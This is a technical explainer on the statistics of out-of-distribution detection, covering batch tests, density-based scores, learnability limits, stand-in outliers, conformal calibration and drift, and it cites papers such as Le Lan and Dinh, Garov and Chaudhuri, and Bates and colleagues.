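A batch alarm doesn't show which inputs are unusual, so Zhou and colleagues split both statistics into contributions from individual images, which lets an operator inspect the largest contributors first. Their guarantee covers only the batch, however, and they suggest following an alarm with a detector that judges one input at a time.

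That second detector still faces the single-input limits and misses as large a share of the unusual inputs as before, but its flags are more likely to be right after a batch alarm. In the earlier example, where one input in 1,000 was unusual, the best detector for the two bell curves was right in only 1.3% of its flags at a 5% false-alarm rate. If a batch alarm correctly shows that about 10% of the inputs are unusual, 59% of that detector's flags in the batch are right at the same false-alarm rate.

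### Inputs that depend on one another

The exponents apply to independent inputs. Consecutive video frames may be nearly identical. If each scene gives ten frames with the same score, 2,130 frames provide only as much evidence as 213 independent inputs. If every input is a copy of the first, a batch provides no more evidence than one input.

Dependence can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator sets the entropy test's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on batches of 213 independent inputs. The test then flags a batch when at least about 35% of its inputs have high entropy. If the inputs come in runs of ten with the same score, the share of high-entropy inputs varies much more from batch to batch, and the test flags about 30% of normal batches.

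Chakraborty and colleagues extend their guarantee to groups of related inputs, but dependence can make it useless. When TV is 0.1 and inputs come in groups of ten, the bound guarantees nothing at any batch size once dependence strength reaches 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is pessimistic, since independent groups still provide new evidence.

A permutation test can fail in the same way because it treats every split of the pool as equally likely. Frames from one video resemble each other, so a batch from one normal video can look unlike a reference set from other normal videos. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 65 attacked videos from two classes, using 40-frame clips. It detected 81.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms when comparing pairs of normal clips. Their proof doesn't cover correlated frames, but if the clips are independent of each other, an operator can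 restore the guarantee by shuffling whole clips instead of frames. Each clip then counts as only one input.

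## What if the distribution of unusual inputs is unknown?

A defender who knows P1 can flag the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, but defenders usually have many normal inputs and little idea of what else will arrive. Without some assumption about P1, no detector is guaranteed to catch anything, even if P1 barely overlaps with P0.

### A blind spot in every detector

Take any detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, and suppose that P0 is continuous, like a bell curve.

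1. The detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. Among the inputs it accepts, choose a small set B with P0(B) = 0.001.
2. Let P1 be P0 restricted to B. Its density is 1,000 times that of P0 inside B and zero elsewhere.
3. The total variation is P1(B) − P0(B) = 1 − 0.001 = 0.999.
4. The detector accepts everything in B, so its detection rate is zero.

A defender who knew B could flag it and catch every unusual input with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. Without knowing B, the defender can't exploit the large total variation. Flagging at random doesn't help much either. If a detector's flagging probabilities average 5% over normal inputs, some inputs must have a flagging probability of 5% or less. If B contains only such inputs, the detector catches at most 5% of unusual inputs.

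At a fixed false-alarm rate, a detector that catches more of one kind of unusual input catches less of another. If P0 is divided into 100 equally likely groups of inputs, and P1 could be P0 restricted to any one of them, the detector's average detection rate over the 100 possibilities equals its false-alarm rate, even though the total variation between P0 and P1 is 0.99 in every case. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) cites a similar result from concurrent work, that no test does better than chance against an unspecified distribution of outliers.

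There is no particular reason to expect unusual inputs to fall in a detector's blind spot unless an opponent chooses them. A detector can work well if the defender correctly guesses where unusual inputs tend to fall.

### Flagging improbable inputs

A defender who doesn't know the distribution of unusual inputs would naturally assume that they fall where normal inputs are rare, and so flag inputs with a low density under P0. For the two bell curves, N(0,1) and N(2,1), this means flagging both tails of N(0,1). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags x above 1.96 or below −1.96 and catches 51.6% of unusual inputs, compared with 63.9% for the likelihood ratio. The AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.855. The detector does worse because half of its false alarms come from the left tail, where there are almost no unusual inputs.

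This is the best possible guarantee if the defender knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Suppose P1 could be N(2,1) or N(−2,1). Against an even mixture of the two, the likelihood ratio grows with the distance from zero, so flagging both tails is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and it catches 51.6%. Any detector's detection rate against the mixture is the average of its rates against the two distributions, so no detector can exceed 51.6% against both.

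The guess fails when unusual inputs fall where normal ones are common. If P1 is a narrow bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variation is about 0.80, but the low-density rule catches almost none of the unusual inputs. Le Lan and Dinh note a similar failure with images in earlier research, where generative models, which can estimate the density of an image, were trained on CIFAR-10 and failed to identify house numbers as outliers. Some researchers blamed errors in the estimated densities, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect estimate would not guarantee that outliers are detected.

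### Densities depend on the coordinates

Suppose normal inputs are squares with sides spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm. A defender can describe each square by its side a, its area a² or the reciprocal 1/a. All three contain the same information, but flagging the 5% of squares with the lowest density gives different results depending on which one the defender uses.

| Description | Density | Squares flagged |
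|---|---|---|
| Side, a | constant | no preference |
| Area, a² | proportional to 1/a | sides above 9.5 cm |
| Reciprocal, 1/a | proportional to a² | sides below 0.5 cm |

The reason is the change-of-variables formula. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, then

density of f(x) = p(x)/|f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads inputs apart and rises where f pushes them together. With several coordinates, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches volume, replaces f′(x).

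Le Lan and Dinh use the formula to show how little a density reveals by itself:

- A change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere. With one coordinate, the defender replaces x with the share of normal inputs below x. With more coordinates, the defender does this for each one in turn, given the values of those before it.
- A change of coordinates can also impose almost any ranking. Let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Stretching the last coordinate by a factor of p/s at each point turns the density p into p/(p/s) = s.
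- With at least two coordinates, a normal input and an outlier can exchange densities while the distribution as a whole stays the same. The construction first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small region so that the two points swap places, and finally undoes the first step.

The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because changing coordinates divides p1 and p0 by the same factor. Flagging low density is equivalent to using the likelihood ratio with a uniform P1. A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another, so choosing the coordinates implicitly assumes a particular P1.

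A classifier's ideal class probabilities don't depend on the coordinates either, so this objection doesn't apply to entropy. But uncertainty about the class still need not follow the likelihood ratio.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values already result from many choices, such as how the camera sensor is tuned and how the image is shrunk. This is their answer to the objection that images arrive as pixels and nobody scrambles their coordinates to defeat a detector. They also construct an example in ordinary pixel values, where most pixels are nearly black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density rule flags only the dark grey ones. White pixels are about a thousand times rarer than black ones, but the black ones are spread over a range of colours with a thousand times the volume, so both have the same density.

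The formula applies to continuous inputs, whereas a stored image has a finite number of possible values. Relabelling these values does not change their probabilities, but how a defender groups them affects which inputs look unusual. In an example from Li and colleagues, a collection has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breed frequencies makes each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed, so dogs look more unusual. If the goal is to detect other animals, the model should use the frequencies of dogs and cats rather than breeds.

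Some researchers test for typicality by flagging inputs whose log-density is far above or below its average. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all draws from a standard normal distribution lie about 55 units from the centre, so a point at the centre is atypical even though the density is highest there. But Li and colleagues point out that the same point looks typical if the defender checks the average of its coordinates instead of its distance from the centre. The test also fails if the defender switches to coordinates that make the density constant, because every input then has the average log-density.

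### Better density models can detect worse

Since low density is only a guess at the likelihood ratio, improving the density estimate can make detection worse. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the two bell curves. The defender models normal inputs as N(μ,1) and flags any input with low density under this model. The table gives the model's error as the KL divergence of P0 from the model, which is μ²/2.

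| Model of normal inputs | KL divergence (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| N(−1,1) | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| N(0,1), the true distribution | 0 | 0.855 |
| N(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.500 |

Moving the model to the left makes its density fall as x rises over nearly all inputs, which is the right ranking for this P1. As μ goes to minus infinity, the AUROC approaches the optimal 0.921 while the KL divergence grows without limit. The models at μ = −1 and μ = 1 are equally inaccurate, but the model at −1 is close to the best possible detector, while the model at 1 is no better than guessing.

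Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models. They fitted a bell curve to each ImageNet class in a network's feature space, using the measured spread of the features. As they gradually replaced this spread with an equal spread in every direction, the model fitted normal images worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They also trained normalizing flows, which are generative models that compute exact densities, on celebrity photographs and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the photographs worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit reduced the AUROC.

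Li and colleagues found similar trouble with a more modern generative model, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model had been trained on ImageNet, and they used its training loss as an approximate measure of likelihood. It detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them.

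### What can a detector learn from normal inputs alone?

Learning theory asks whether some training procedure must succeed, given enough data, for every pair of distributions in some large class. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this for a learner that sees only normal inputs. They use two definitions of success:

- Under risk, the learner's expected error must approach that of the best available rule. Leaving aside mistakes about the class of a normal input, the error is (1 − η) × false-alarm rate + η × miss rate, where η is the share of inputs that are unusual.
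- Under AUC, the learner's expected AUROC must approach that of the best available ranking.

In both cases, the gap must shrink to zero at a rate that holds for every pair in the class.

Fang and colleagues prove that, except for trivial sets of rules, learning under risk is impossible if the class includes every pair of distributions. The learner doesn't know η. The error of any rule it produces is a weighted average of two fixed rates, so a graph of that error against η is a straight line. The best possible error is close to zero when η is close to 0 or 1, because a rule can then accept everything or flag everything, but for the two bell curves it is 15.9% at η = ½. A straight line can't be near zero at both ends and 15.9% in the middle. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper, illustrates this with the energy score, whose measured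 errors form straight lines, while the best possible error forms a bent line when the distributions overlap.

This result matters less to an operator who fixes the false-alarm rate instead of minimising the combined error. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning is possible for some overlapping distributions if the learner knows η.

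The impossibility result for AUROC is more serious, because AUROC doesn't depend on η. Fang and colleagues show that a learner would need a ranking that is nearly optimal for every P1 that could occur with the same P0. If P1 could be either N(2,1) or N(−2,1), the best AUROC is 0.921 in each case, but the optimal rankings are opposites, so no single ranking can average more than 0.855 over the two. More data from P0 can't help, because the training data look the same in both cases.

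The distributions overlap in these examples, so Fang and colleagues next consider pairs that don't. In ordinary supervised learning, a set of rules can be learned if its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, and it is usually finite for neural networks of a fixed size. Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension isn't enough for detection if every input is flagged by at least one rule and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. They prove a similar result for AUC.

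For fully connected networks, learning under these conditions is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but the number of samples needed can still be impractical. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if half of the inputs are unusual, a learner that must handle every non-overlapping pair of ordinary and unusual distributions needs more samples than a third of the number of possible inputs to guarantee an error below 25%. There are about 10^7,398 possible 32-by-32 colour images, so collecting enough samples would be impossible in practice.

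### Why separate distributions aren't enough

Fang and colleagues fix the amount of training data in advance and limit the set of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri drop both restrictions and still find that learning is impossible for some distributions that don't overlap. Their proof uses single numbers as inputs. Let λ be the highest expected error allowed for the learner on any pair.

1. Let normal inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose the learner almost always stops within M samples.
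2. Now remove the normal inputs from a gap much narrower than 1/M, moving their probability to a distant point, and let every unusual input equal one number y inside the gap. M samples would almost never have landed in the gap anyway, so the learner behaves almost exactly as before.
3. If the learner accepts y, it misses every unusual input and its error is at least η. It can therefore accept y with probability at most about λ/η.
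4. This holds for every y between 0 and 1. When there is no gap, the learner thus accepts on average at most λ/η of normal inputs, and its expected false-alarm rate is at least 1 − λ/η.
5. Its error without the gap is then at least (1 − η)(1 − λ/η). Since this can't exceed λ, it follows that λ ≥ η(1 − η).

At η = ½, no learner can guarantee an expected error below 25%. At η = 10%, the limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from accepting everything. The proof uses very simple rules with VC dimension 1, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. It therefore disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever one of the rules makes almost no errors of either type and ordinary supervised learning is possible with the same rules.

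### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri then ask which added assumptions restore learning, either uniform or non-uniform. In uniform learning, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance and is the same for every pair of distributions in the class. In non-uniform learning, the learner draws samples until its stopping rule is met. It always stops eventually and meets its accuracy target with high probability, but the number of samples depends on the unknown P0 and may be arbitrarily large.

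The table gives their results. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its inputs can fall.

| Assumption about P0 and P1 | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Supports don't overlap | No | No |
| Supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the width of P0's support has a known limit |
| No overlap, and P0 or P1 has a smooth density | Yes | If the width of P0's support has a known limit |
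| No overlap, and P0's support is convex | No, with two or more coordinates | No, with two or more coordinates |
| No overlap, P0's support is convex, and P0 has a density | Yes | No, even if the width is limited |

With a minimum gap between normal and unusual inputs, the learner accepts every input within τ of a training sample and never accepts an unusual one, because none can be that close to a normal input. False alarms become rarer as the samples fill the support of P0. Without a limit on its width, P0 might consist of any number of distant clusters. If there are twice as many equally likely clusters as samples, at least half contain no sample, and the learner can't determine whether an empty region is normal. So no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every P0, but a non-uniform learner can first sample until it has determined how widely P0 is spread.

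The smoothness assumption is Hölder continuity, which limits the difference in density between two points to C times a fixed power of the distance between them. If P1 is smooth, its density, which is zero on the support of P0, must stay low nearby, so small regions around the training samples contain few unusual inputs. If P0 is smooth, its density must be low near any unusual input, so the learner can estimate that density and accept only the regions where the estimate is high enough. This gives density-based detection a guarantee, but only in coordinates where the assumption holds. Changing coordinates can change τ and C, so the defender has to state a guess about smoothness that an ordinary density score leaves implicit.

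A convex support contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the learner can accept the smallest convex region that contains all the training samples. This works when inputs have one coordinate, but it fails if nearly all normal inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because the region drawn from a finite sample misses almost all of the edge. Requiring P0 to have a density rules out this case, because the edge then has zero probability.

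Fang and colleagues also have positive results. One applies when an even mixture of P0 and P1 has a density between 1/b and b relative to a known finite reference measure. This stops P1 from concentrating all its probability in an arbitrarily small region, as it does in the impossibility proofs. If the set of rules is also limited in complexity and includes one that makes no errors, detection is learnable under risk.

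These guarantees may require an enormous number of samples. For the minimum-gap rule, Garov and Chaudhuri cover the support with small cubes, and the bound on the number of samples is proportional to the number of cubes. In ten dimensions, with a support up to ten times as wide as the gap, they allow for up to about 10^18 cubes. Data that occupy only a small part of the space would need fewer cubes. The defender also can't check the gap using normal inputs alone. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real distributions are completely separate, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to two sets of images makes their supports overlap.

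The negative results don't show that detectors must fail on ordinary data, because each proof uses the worst pair of distributions for the learner. Garov and Chaudhuri note that nobody chooses benchmark images this way, and they suggest studying average cases instead.

### Training on stand-in unusual inputs

A defender can make the guess about P1 explicit by collecting or generating stand-ins for unusual inputs, with distribution Q. A detector trained to separate Q from P0 learns to approximate the likelihood ratio of Q to P0, which doesn't depend on the coordinates.

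Stand-ins can differ from the real unusual inputs and still give the optimal detector. For example, if normal inputs follow P0 = N(0,1) and unusual inputs follow P1 = N(2,1), stand-ins from N(1,1) give the optimal detector because their likelihood ratio to P0 also increases with x. But stand-ins from N(−2,1) give a detector that flags the left tail and catches about 0.01% of unusual inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

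Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, introduced a method of this kind in January 2026. It uses another formula for total variation:

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest value of the average of T under P minus the average of T under Q, over all functions T with values between −½ and ½.

Setting T to ½ on an event A and −½ elsewhere gives P(A) − Q(A), so the formula agrees with the usual definition. Their method, TV-OOD, adds a layer to a trained classifier to play the role of T:

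1. Normal images keep their class labels, from 1 to K, and stand-ins get the label K + 1.
2. The layer gives every pair of an image x and a label y a number T(x, y). Training increases T for correctly matched pairs relative to pairs in which image and label are drawn independently.
3. For a new image, the score is T for the predicted class minus a weighted average of T over all K + 1 labels. The detector flags the image if the score is low.

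With a single normal class and equal numbers of normal and stand-in images, the quantity that training maximises is half the total variation between P0 and Q. The ideal T then depends only on which density is larger, so the ideal score has two values and can't rank images with the same value. Two values are enough if the distributions don't overlap, as Ma and colleagues assume. If they do overlap, a defender who needs a low false-alarm rate has to rely on score differences that the ideal solution wouldn't contain.

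The stand-ins for CIFAR-100 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR. The stand-ins for ImageNet came from two smaller collections. Ma and colleagues also made stand-ins by cutting images into 64 blocks and rearranging the blocks. They tested on other collections, mainly of textures, scenery, house numbers, and plants and animals. The table gives average miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

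| Normal images and network | Maximum class probability | TV-OOD without collected stand-ins | TV-OOD with collected stand-ins | Best other method with collected stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 78.6% | 46.0% | 24.9% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.6% | 41.6% | 27.4% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 44.9% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 48.1% | 30.0% | 22.3% | 23.0% |

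Collected stand-ins cut TV-OOD's miss rate in every row, but part of its lead over other methods comes from the rearranged images. With DenseNet, the best competitor's miss rate fell from 47.6% to 32.5% when Ma and colleagues trained it on these images too. TV-OOD's miss rate without the rearranged images was 44.5%, even with the collected stand-ins. ViM, an earlier method that combines features and logits, had a miss rate of only 28.7% with no stand-ins. On ImageNet, TV-OOD was barely ahead of its closest competitors.

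The choice of total variation seemed to matter. In a comparison without collected stand-ins, replacing it with KL divergence raised the miss rate on ImageNet from 30.0% to 41.8%, and an ordinary classifier trained to separate normal images from stand-ins missed 45.6%. Ma and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work.

These results depend on how well the stand-ins represent the unusual inputs that the detector will meet. Li and colleagues' detector trained on cups and skyscrapers, for example, caught bottles but not hamsters. The definition of total variation gives a limit on how much performance can drop:

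detection rate on P1 ≥ detection rate on Q − TV(P1, Q).

If a detector catches 78% of new stand-ins drawn from Q and the total variation distance TV(P1, Q) is 0.1, it must catch at least 68% of the real unusual inputs, which come from P1. But the defender doesn't know P1, so they can't compute this distance. If P1 and Q have no images in common, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. The detector may still work in that case if the two kinds of image differ from normal ones in similar ways.

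## What if normal inputs are known only from a sample, or change over time?

A defender knows P0 only through a finite set of normal inputs collected in the past. The set may be too small to place the threshold accurately, and densities estimated from it may be wrong. It may also include some unusual inputs by mistake, and normal inputs may have changed since the defender collected it. Each of these problems affects the error rates differently.

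### Setting a threshold from a sample

Suppose the operator has n normal inputs that the developers did not use for training. The conformal p-value of a new input with score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least s) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the input if p ≤ α, where α is the target false-alarm rate. For example, with 99 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, it flags a new input if four or fewer of the 99 score as high or higher.

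This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any P0 and any score. It requires only that the calibration inputs and the new normal input are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give a short proof based on ranks:

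1. Rank all n + 1 scores from the highest down, and let R be the rank of the new input. If no scores tie, p = R/(n + 1).
2. By exchangeability, R is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1.
3. The probability that R ≤ α(n + 1) is therefore α(n + 1), rounded down, divided by n + 1. This is at most α.
4. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make false alarms rarer.

The calibration inputs have to be ones the network wasn't trained on, because networks are usually more confident about their training inputs. A threshold set using scores from training inputs would be too low.

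With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A detector with a false-alarm level of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 of them, because with fewer its p-values are never low enough to flag an input.

The guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration samples. Operators who each drew their own sample would set different thresholds, some too low and others too high. For a continuous score, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). With n = 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of α = 5%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of operators would get a rate between 4.3% and 5.7%.

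Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographs of house numbers. They drew 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images, of which there were more than 520,000. The 53 measured rates varied almost exactly as the theory predicts.

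*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration inputs for most purposes. That is enough for a false-alarm target of 5%, but it works poorly for a very low target. With 999 inputs and a 0.1% target, the detector flags only inputs that score higher than every calibration input, and about one operator in seven would get a false-alarm rate above 0.2%. An operator who wants more certainty can lower the threshold on p. With 1,000 inputs, flagging only when p is at most 4.1% keeps the actual false-alarm rate below 5% for at least 90% of operators, but it also lowers the detection rate.

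Conformal calibration does not guarantee any detection rate. If the score is a random number, the p-value is still valid, but a detector set to flag 5% of normal inputs also flags only 5% of unusual ones. Against the strongest attack in Kalita and Singh's comparison, maximum class probability had an AUROC of 0.02, so even a perfectly calibrated threshold on that score would detect almost none of the adversarial inputs.

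Combining p-values over a batch can break even the false-alarm guarantee, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration sample. If that sample's scores happen to be low, every new input tends to get a p-value that is too small. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms and assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration sample, a nominal 5% test raises false alarms 20.5% of the time. For a batch of 50 and a calibration sample of 1,000, their formula gives about 5.4%, so the problem matters mainly for large batches.

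### Several kinds of normal input

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can have very different rates for different groups. If one group makes up 90% of normal traffic, a detector that flags 2% of that group's inputs and 32% of all other normal inputs has an overall rate of 5%. When normal inputs can come from any one of several distributions, statisticians call the hypothesis that an input is normal a composite null hypothesis.

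Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this idea to programs that try to detect machine-written essays. Let G be the distribution of essays from one group of students, and P1 that of machine-written essays. By the definition of total variation,

false-alarm rate for the group ≥ detection rate − TV(G, P1).

If one group of students writes essays within 0.05 of machine-written ones in total variation, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays wrongly flags at least 75% of that group's essays. If the group makes up a tenth of all students, these errors add at least 7.5 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate. The detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays if the university instead caps every student's false-alarm rate at 1%.

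Garland cites measurements from 2023 in which seven detectors flagged 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. The inequality would explain this if the total variation between these essays and machine-written ones were small, but nobody has measured it. A classifier trained to tell them apart gives only a lower bound, and Garland needs an upper bound. The detectors may simply have used poor scores.

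In Mondrian calibration, an operator who knows which group an input belongs to computes its p-value from that group's calibration inputs alone. Araz and Spannowsky simulated six groups whose normal scores rose from one group to the next. Normal inputs should have an average p-value of about 0.5. When all six groups shared one calibration sample, the average ranged from 0.66 in the first group to 0.33 in the last, even though the overall false-alarm rate was correct. Calibrating each group separately brought the average to 0.5 in every group.

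Calibrating each group separately takes more data. A 0.1% level requires at least 999 calibration inputs per group, or 9,990 for ten groups. The operator also has to define the groups before looking at the scores of new inputs. Separate calibration doesn't make similar distributions easier to distinguish. If a group's distribution is within 0.05 of the distribution of unusual inputs in total variation distance, and the detector flags 5% of the group, it catches at most 10% of the unusual inputs that are judged by that group's threshold.

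### Using estimated densities

A defender with samples of both normal and unusual inputs could estimate the two densities and flag an input when its estimated likelihood ratio exceeds 1. Call the estimates P0′ and P1′. Let TV0 be the total variation between P0 and P0′, and TV1 that between P1 and P1′. The loss from using the estimates has a simple limit:

1. Let A be the set of inputs that the estimated test flags, and A* the set that the best test would flag.
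2. Under the estimated distributions, A has the smallest possible error sum, so its estimated error sum is no larger than that of A*.
3. For any set, replacing the estimated distributions with the true ones changes the false-alarm rate by at most TV0 and the miss rate by at most TV1.
4. Moving from the true error sum of A to its estimated one adds at most TV0 + TV1 to the bound, and moving back to the true error sum of A* adds the same again. Therefore

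error sum of the estimated test ≤ lowest possible error sum + 2(TV0 + TV1).

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose P0 is the bell curve N(0,1) and P1 is N(2,1), and the defender knows P0 exactly but puts the mean of P1 at 2.2. TV1 is then 0.080, so the error sum can rise by at most 0.159 according to the bound. But the threshold moves only from 1 to 1.1, which raises the error sum from 0.317 to 0.320.

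The loss can also come close to the bound. Suppose normal inputs are flips of a fair coin and unusual inputs are flips of a coin that lands heads 53% of the time, but the defender estimates the second coin's chance of heads as 49.9%. The test based on this estimate flags tails instead of heads, so its error sum is 1.03, while the best possible is 0.97. The loss is therefore 0.06, and the bound is 0.062.

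Estimated densities are especially risky at low false-alarm rates. If the defender uses P0′ to compute a threshold for a 0.1% rate and TV0 is 0.01, the true rate could be 1.1%. The defender can avoid this by treating the estimated likelihood ratio as an ordinary score and setting its threshold with conformal p-values from a fresh sample. Errors in the densities then reduce detections, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

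For whole images, TV0 and TV1 may be close to 1, which would make the bound useless. The bound is more practical for an uncertainty score, because the distribution of a single number is much easier to estimate. The lowest possible error sum in the bound is then the lowest among detectors that use only the score.

### When normal inputs drift

Let P0 be the distribution of normal inputs when the operator set the threshold, and P0ⁿ their distribution now. The definition of total variation also limits the effect of drift:

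new false-alarm rate ≤ old false-alarm rate + TV(P0, P0ⁿ).

Under a drift of 0.03, the false-alarm rate of a test set at 5% can therefore rise to 8%. This happens if, for example, a software update distorts images that the detector used to accept, making up 3% of all normal images, and pushes their scores above the threshold.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same limit for conformal prediction and notes that estimating the total variation without knowing the densities is impractical. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is enough to compare the distributions of the scores. The total variation between these can be much smaller than between the input distributions if most of the drift is in features that don't affect the score.

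Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. If normal inputs drift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) while unusual ones stay at N(2,1), the old threshold of 1.645 flags 12.6% of normal inputs. Raising it to 2.145 brings false alarms back to 5%, but detection falls from 63.9% to 44.2% because the two distributions are now closer together.

Barber and colleagues adapt to gradual drift by giving recent calibration inputs more weight. In data on electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so far less often for long periods, while weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. For detection, weighting reduces the effective sample size. If each calibration input counts 1% less than the one after it, their total weight can't exceed 99, so no p-value can be below 1%.

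Another correction weights each calibration input by w, its density under the new distribution of normal inputs divided by its density under the old one. The new input's own weight, w*, takes the place of the 1 in the original formula:

p = (w* + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least s) / (w* + total weight of all calibration inputs).

In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, stretching the normal scores by 25% doubled the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test to about 10%. Weighting with the exact density ratio reduced it to about 4.5%. They also searched a public dataset of particle collisions for signs of a new particle, calibrating on collisions outside the mass range where it might appear. Ordinary collisions inside that range had higher anomaly scores, and without weighting, this difference alone produced a false signal of about 46 standard deviations.

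In practice, the defender has to estimate w from recent inputs. If those include unusual inputs that the detector is supposed to find, the estimated weights can include them in the drift and raise the threshold, so the detector may miss them.

### Harmless drift and new classes

Researchers distinguish covariate shift, which leaves the correct label unchanged, from semantic shift, which introduces new classes. Li and colleagues give the change from photographs to cartoons as an example of covariate shift. An operator might want to accept a cartoon dog but flag an unfamiliar animal. However, a network trained on cats and dogs may assign each class a probability of 0.5 for both images, and a detector that uses only those probabilities cannot tell the images apart.

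*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested this. Its normal inputs were images of familiar classes with a changed appearance, and its OOD inputs were ordinary ImageNet photographs of other classes. The AUROC was 0.61 for the largest logit, 0.59 for the energy score and 0.65 for ViM. A new method that compares the parts of an object and how they fit together reached 0.80. The two kinds of image could therefore be told apart at least partly, but the standard scores mostly failed to separate them.

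Some covariate shifts are harmful. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make a prediction meaningless, with no agreed boundary. The calibration sample should therefore include examples of the changes the operator wants to accept.

Another approach is to monitor the classifier's mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful if it raises the model's average loss too far above its normal level. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when the relationship between inputs and labels changes or when inputs move outside the range of earlier data. Measuring mistakes requires some correct labels, which may arrive late or cost a lot. A rise in average loss also doesn't show which inputs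 are unusual.

### Unusual inputs in the calibration sample

Operators can account for drift by adding recent inputs to the calibration sample, but this can also add unusual inputs. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how this weakens tests that rank each new score among all earlier ones. After a shift, scores from the new kind of input gradually accumulate among the earlier scores, so later inputs of that kind start to look typical. Comparing every input with a fixed reference set avoids this problem, but the set becomes outdated when normal inputs drift harmlessly.

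Suppose that 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are unusual and score higher than every normal input. At a 5% target, the detector flags a new input if at most 49 calibration inputs score at least as high. A normal input always scores below the 30 unusual ones, so the detector flags it only if at most 19 of the 970 normal calibration inputs score at least as high. This happens for about 2.1% of normal inputs instead of 5%.

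With 50 unusual calibration inputs, the detector flags no normal inputs, but it can also miss every unusual one. If the unusual inputs are all copies of the same image, each new copy has a p-value of 51/1,001, or about 5.1%, which is just above the limit, so the detector doesn't flag it. If their scores vary, detection declines more gradually as the number of unusual calibration inputs grows, and with 100 of them the detector misses about half of the new ones.

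Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general bound. For n₀ normal and n₁ unusual calibration inputs,

false-alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the unusual calibration inputs that score no higher than the threshold. If all 30 in the example score above it, F is 0 and the bound is 2.1%. If all 30 score below it, F is 1 and the bound is 5.15%. Contamination can thus raise the false-alarm rate, but only slightly in this case.

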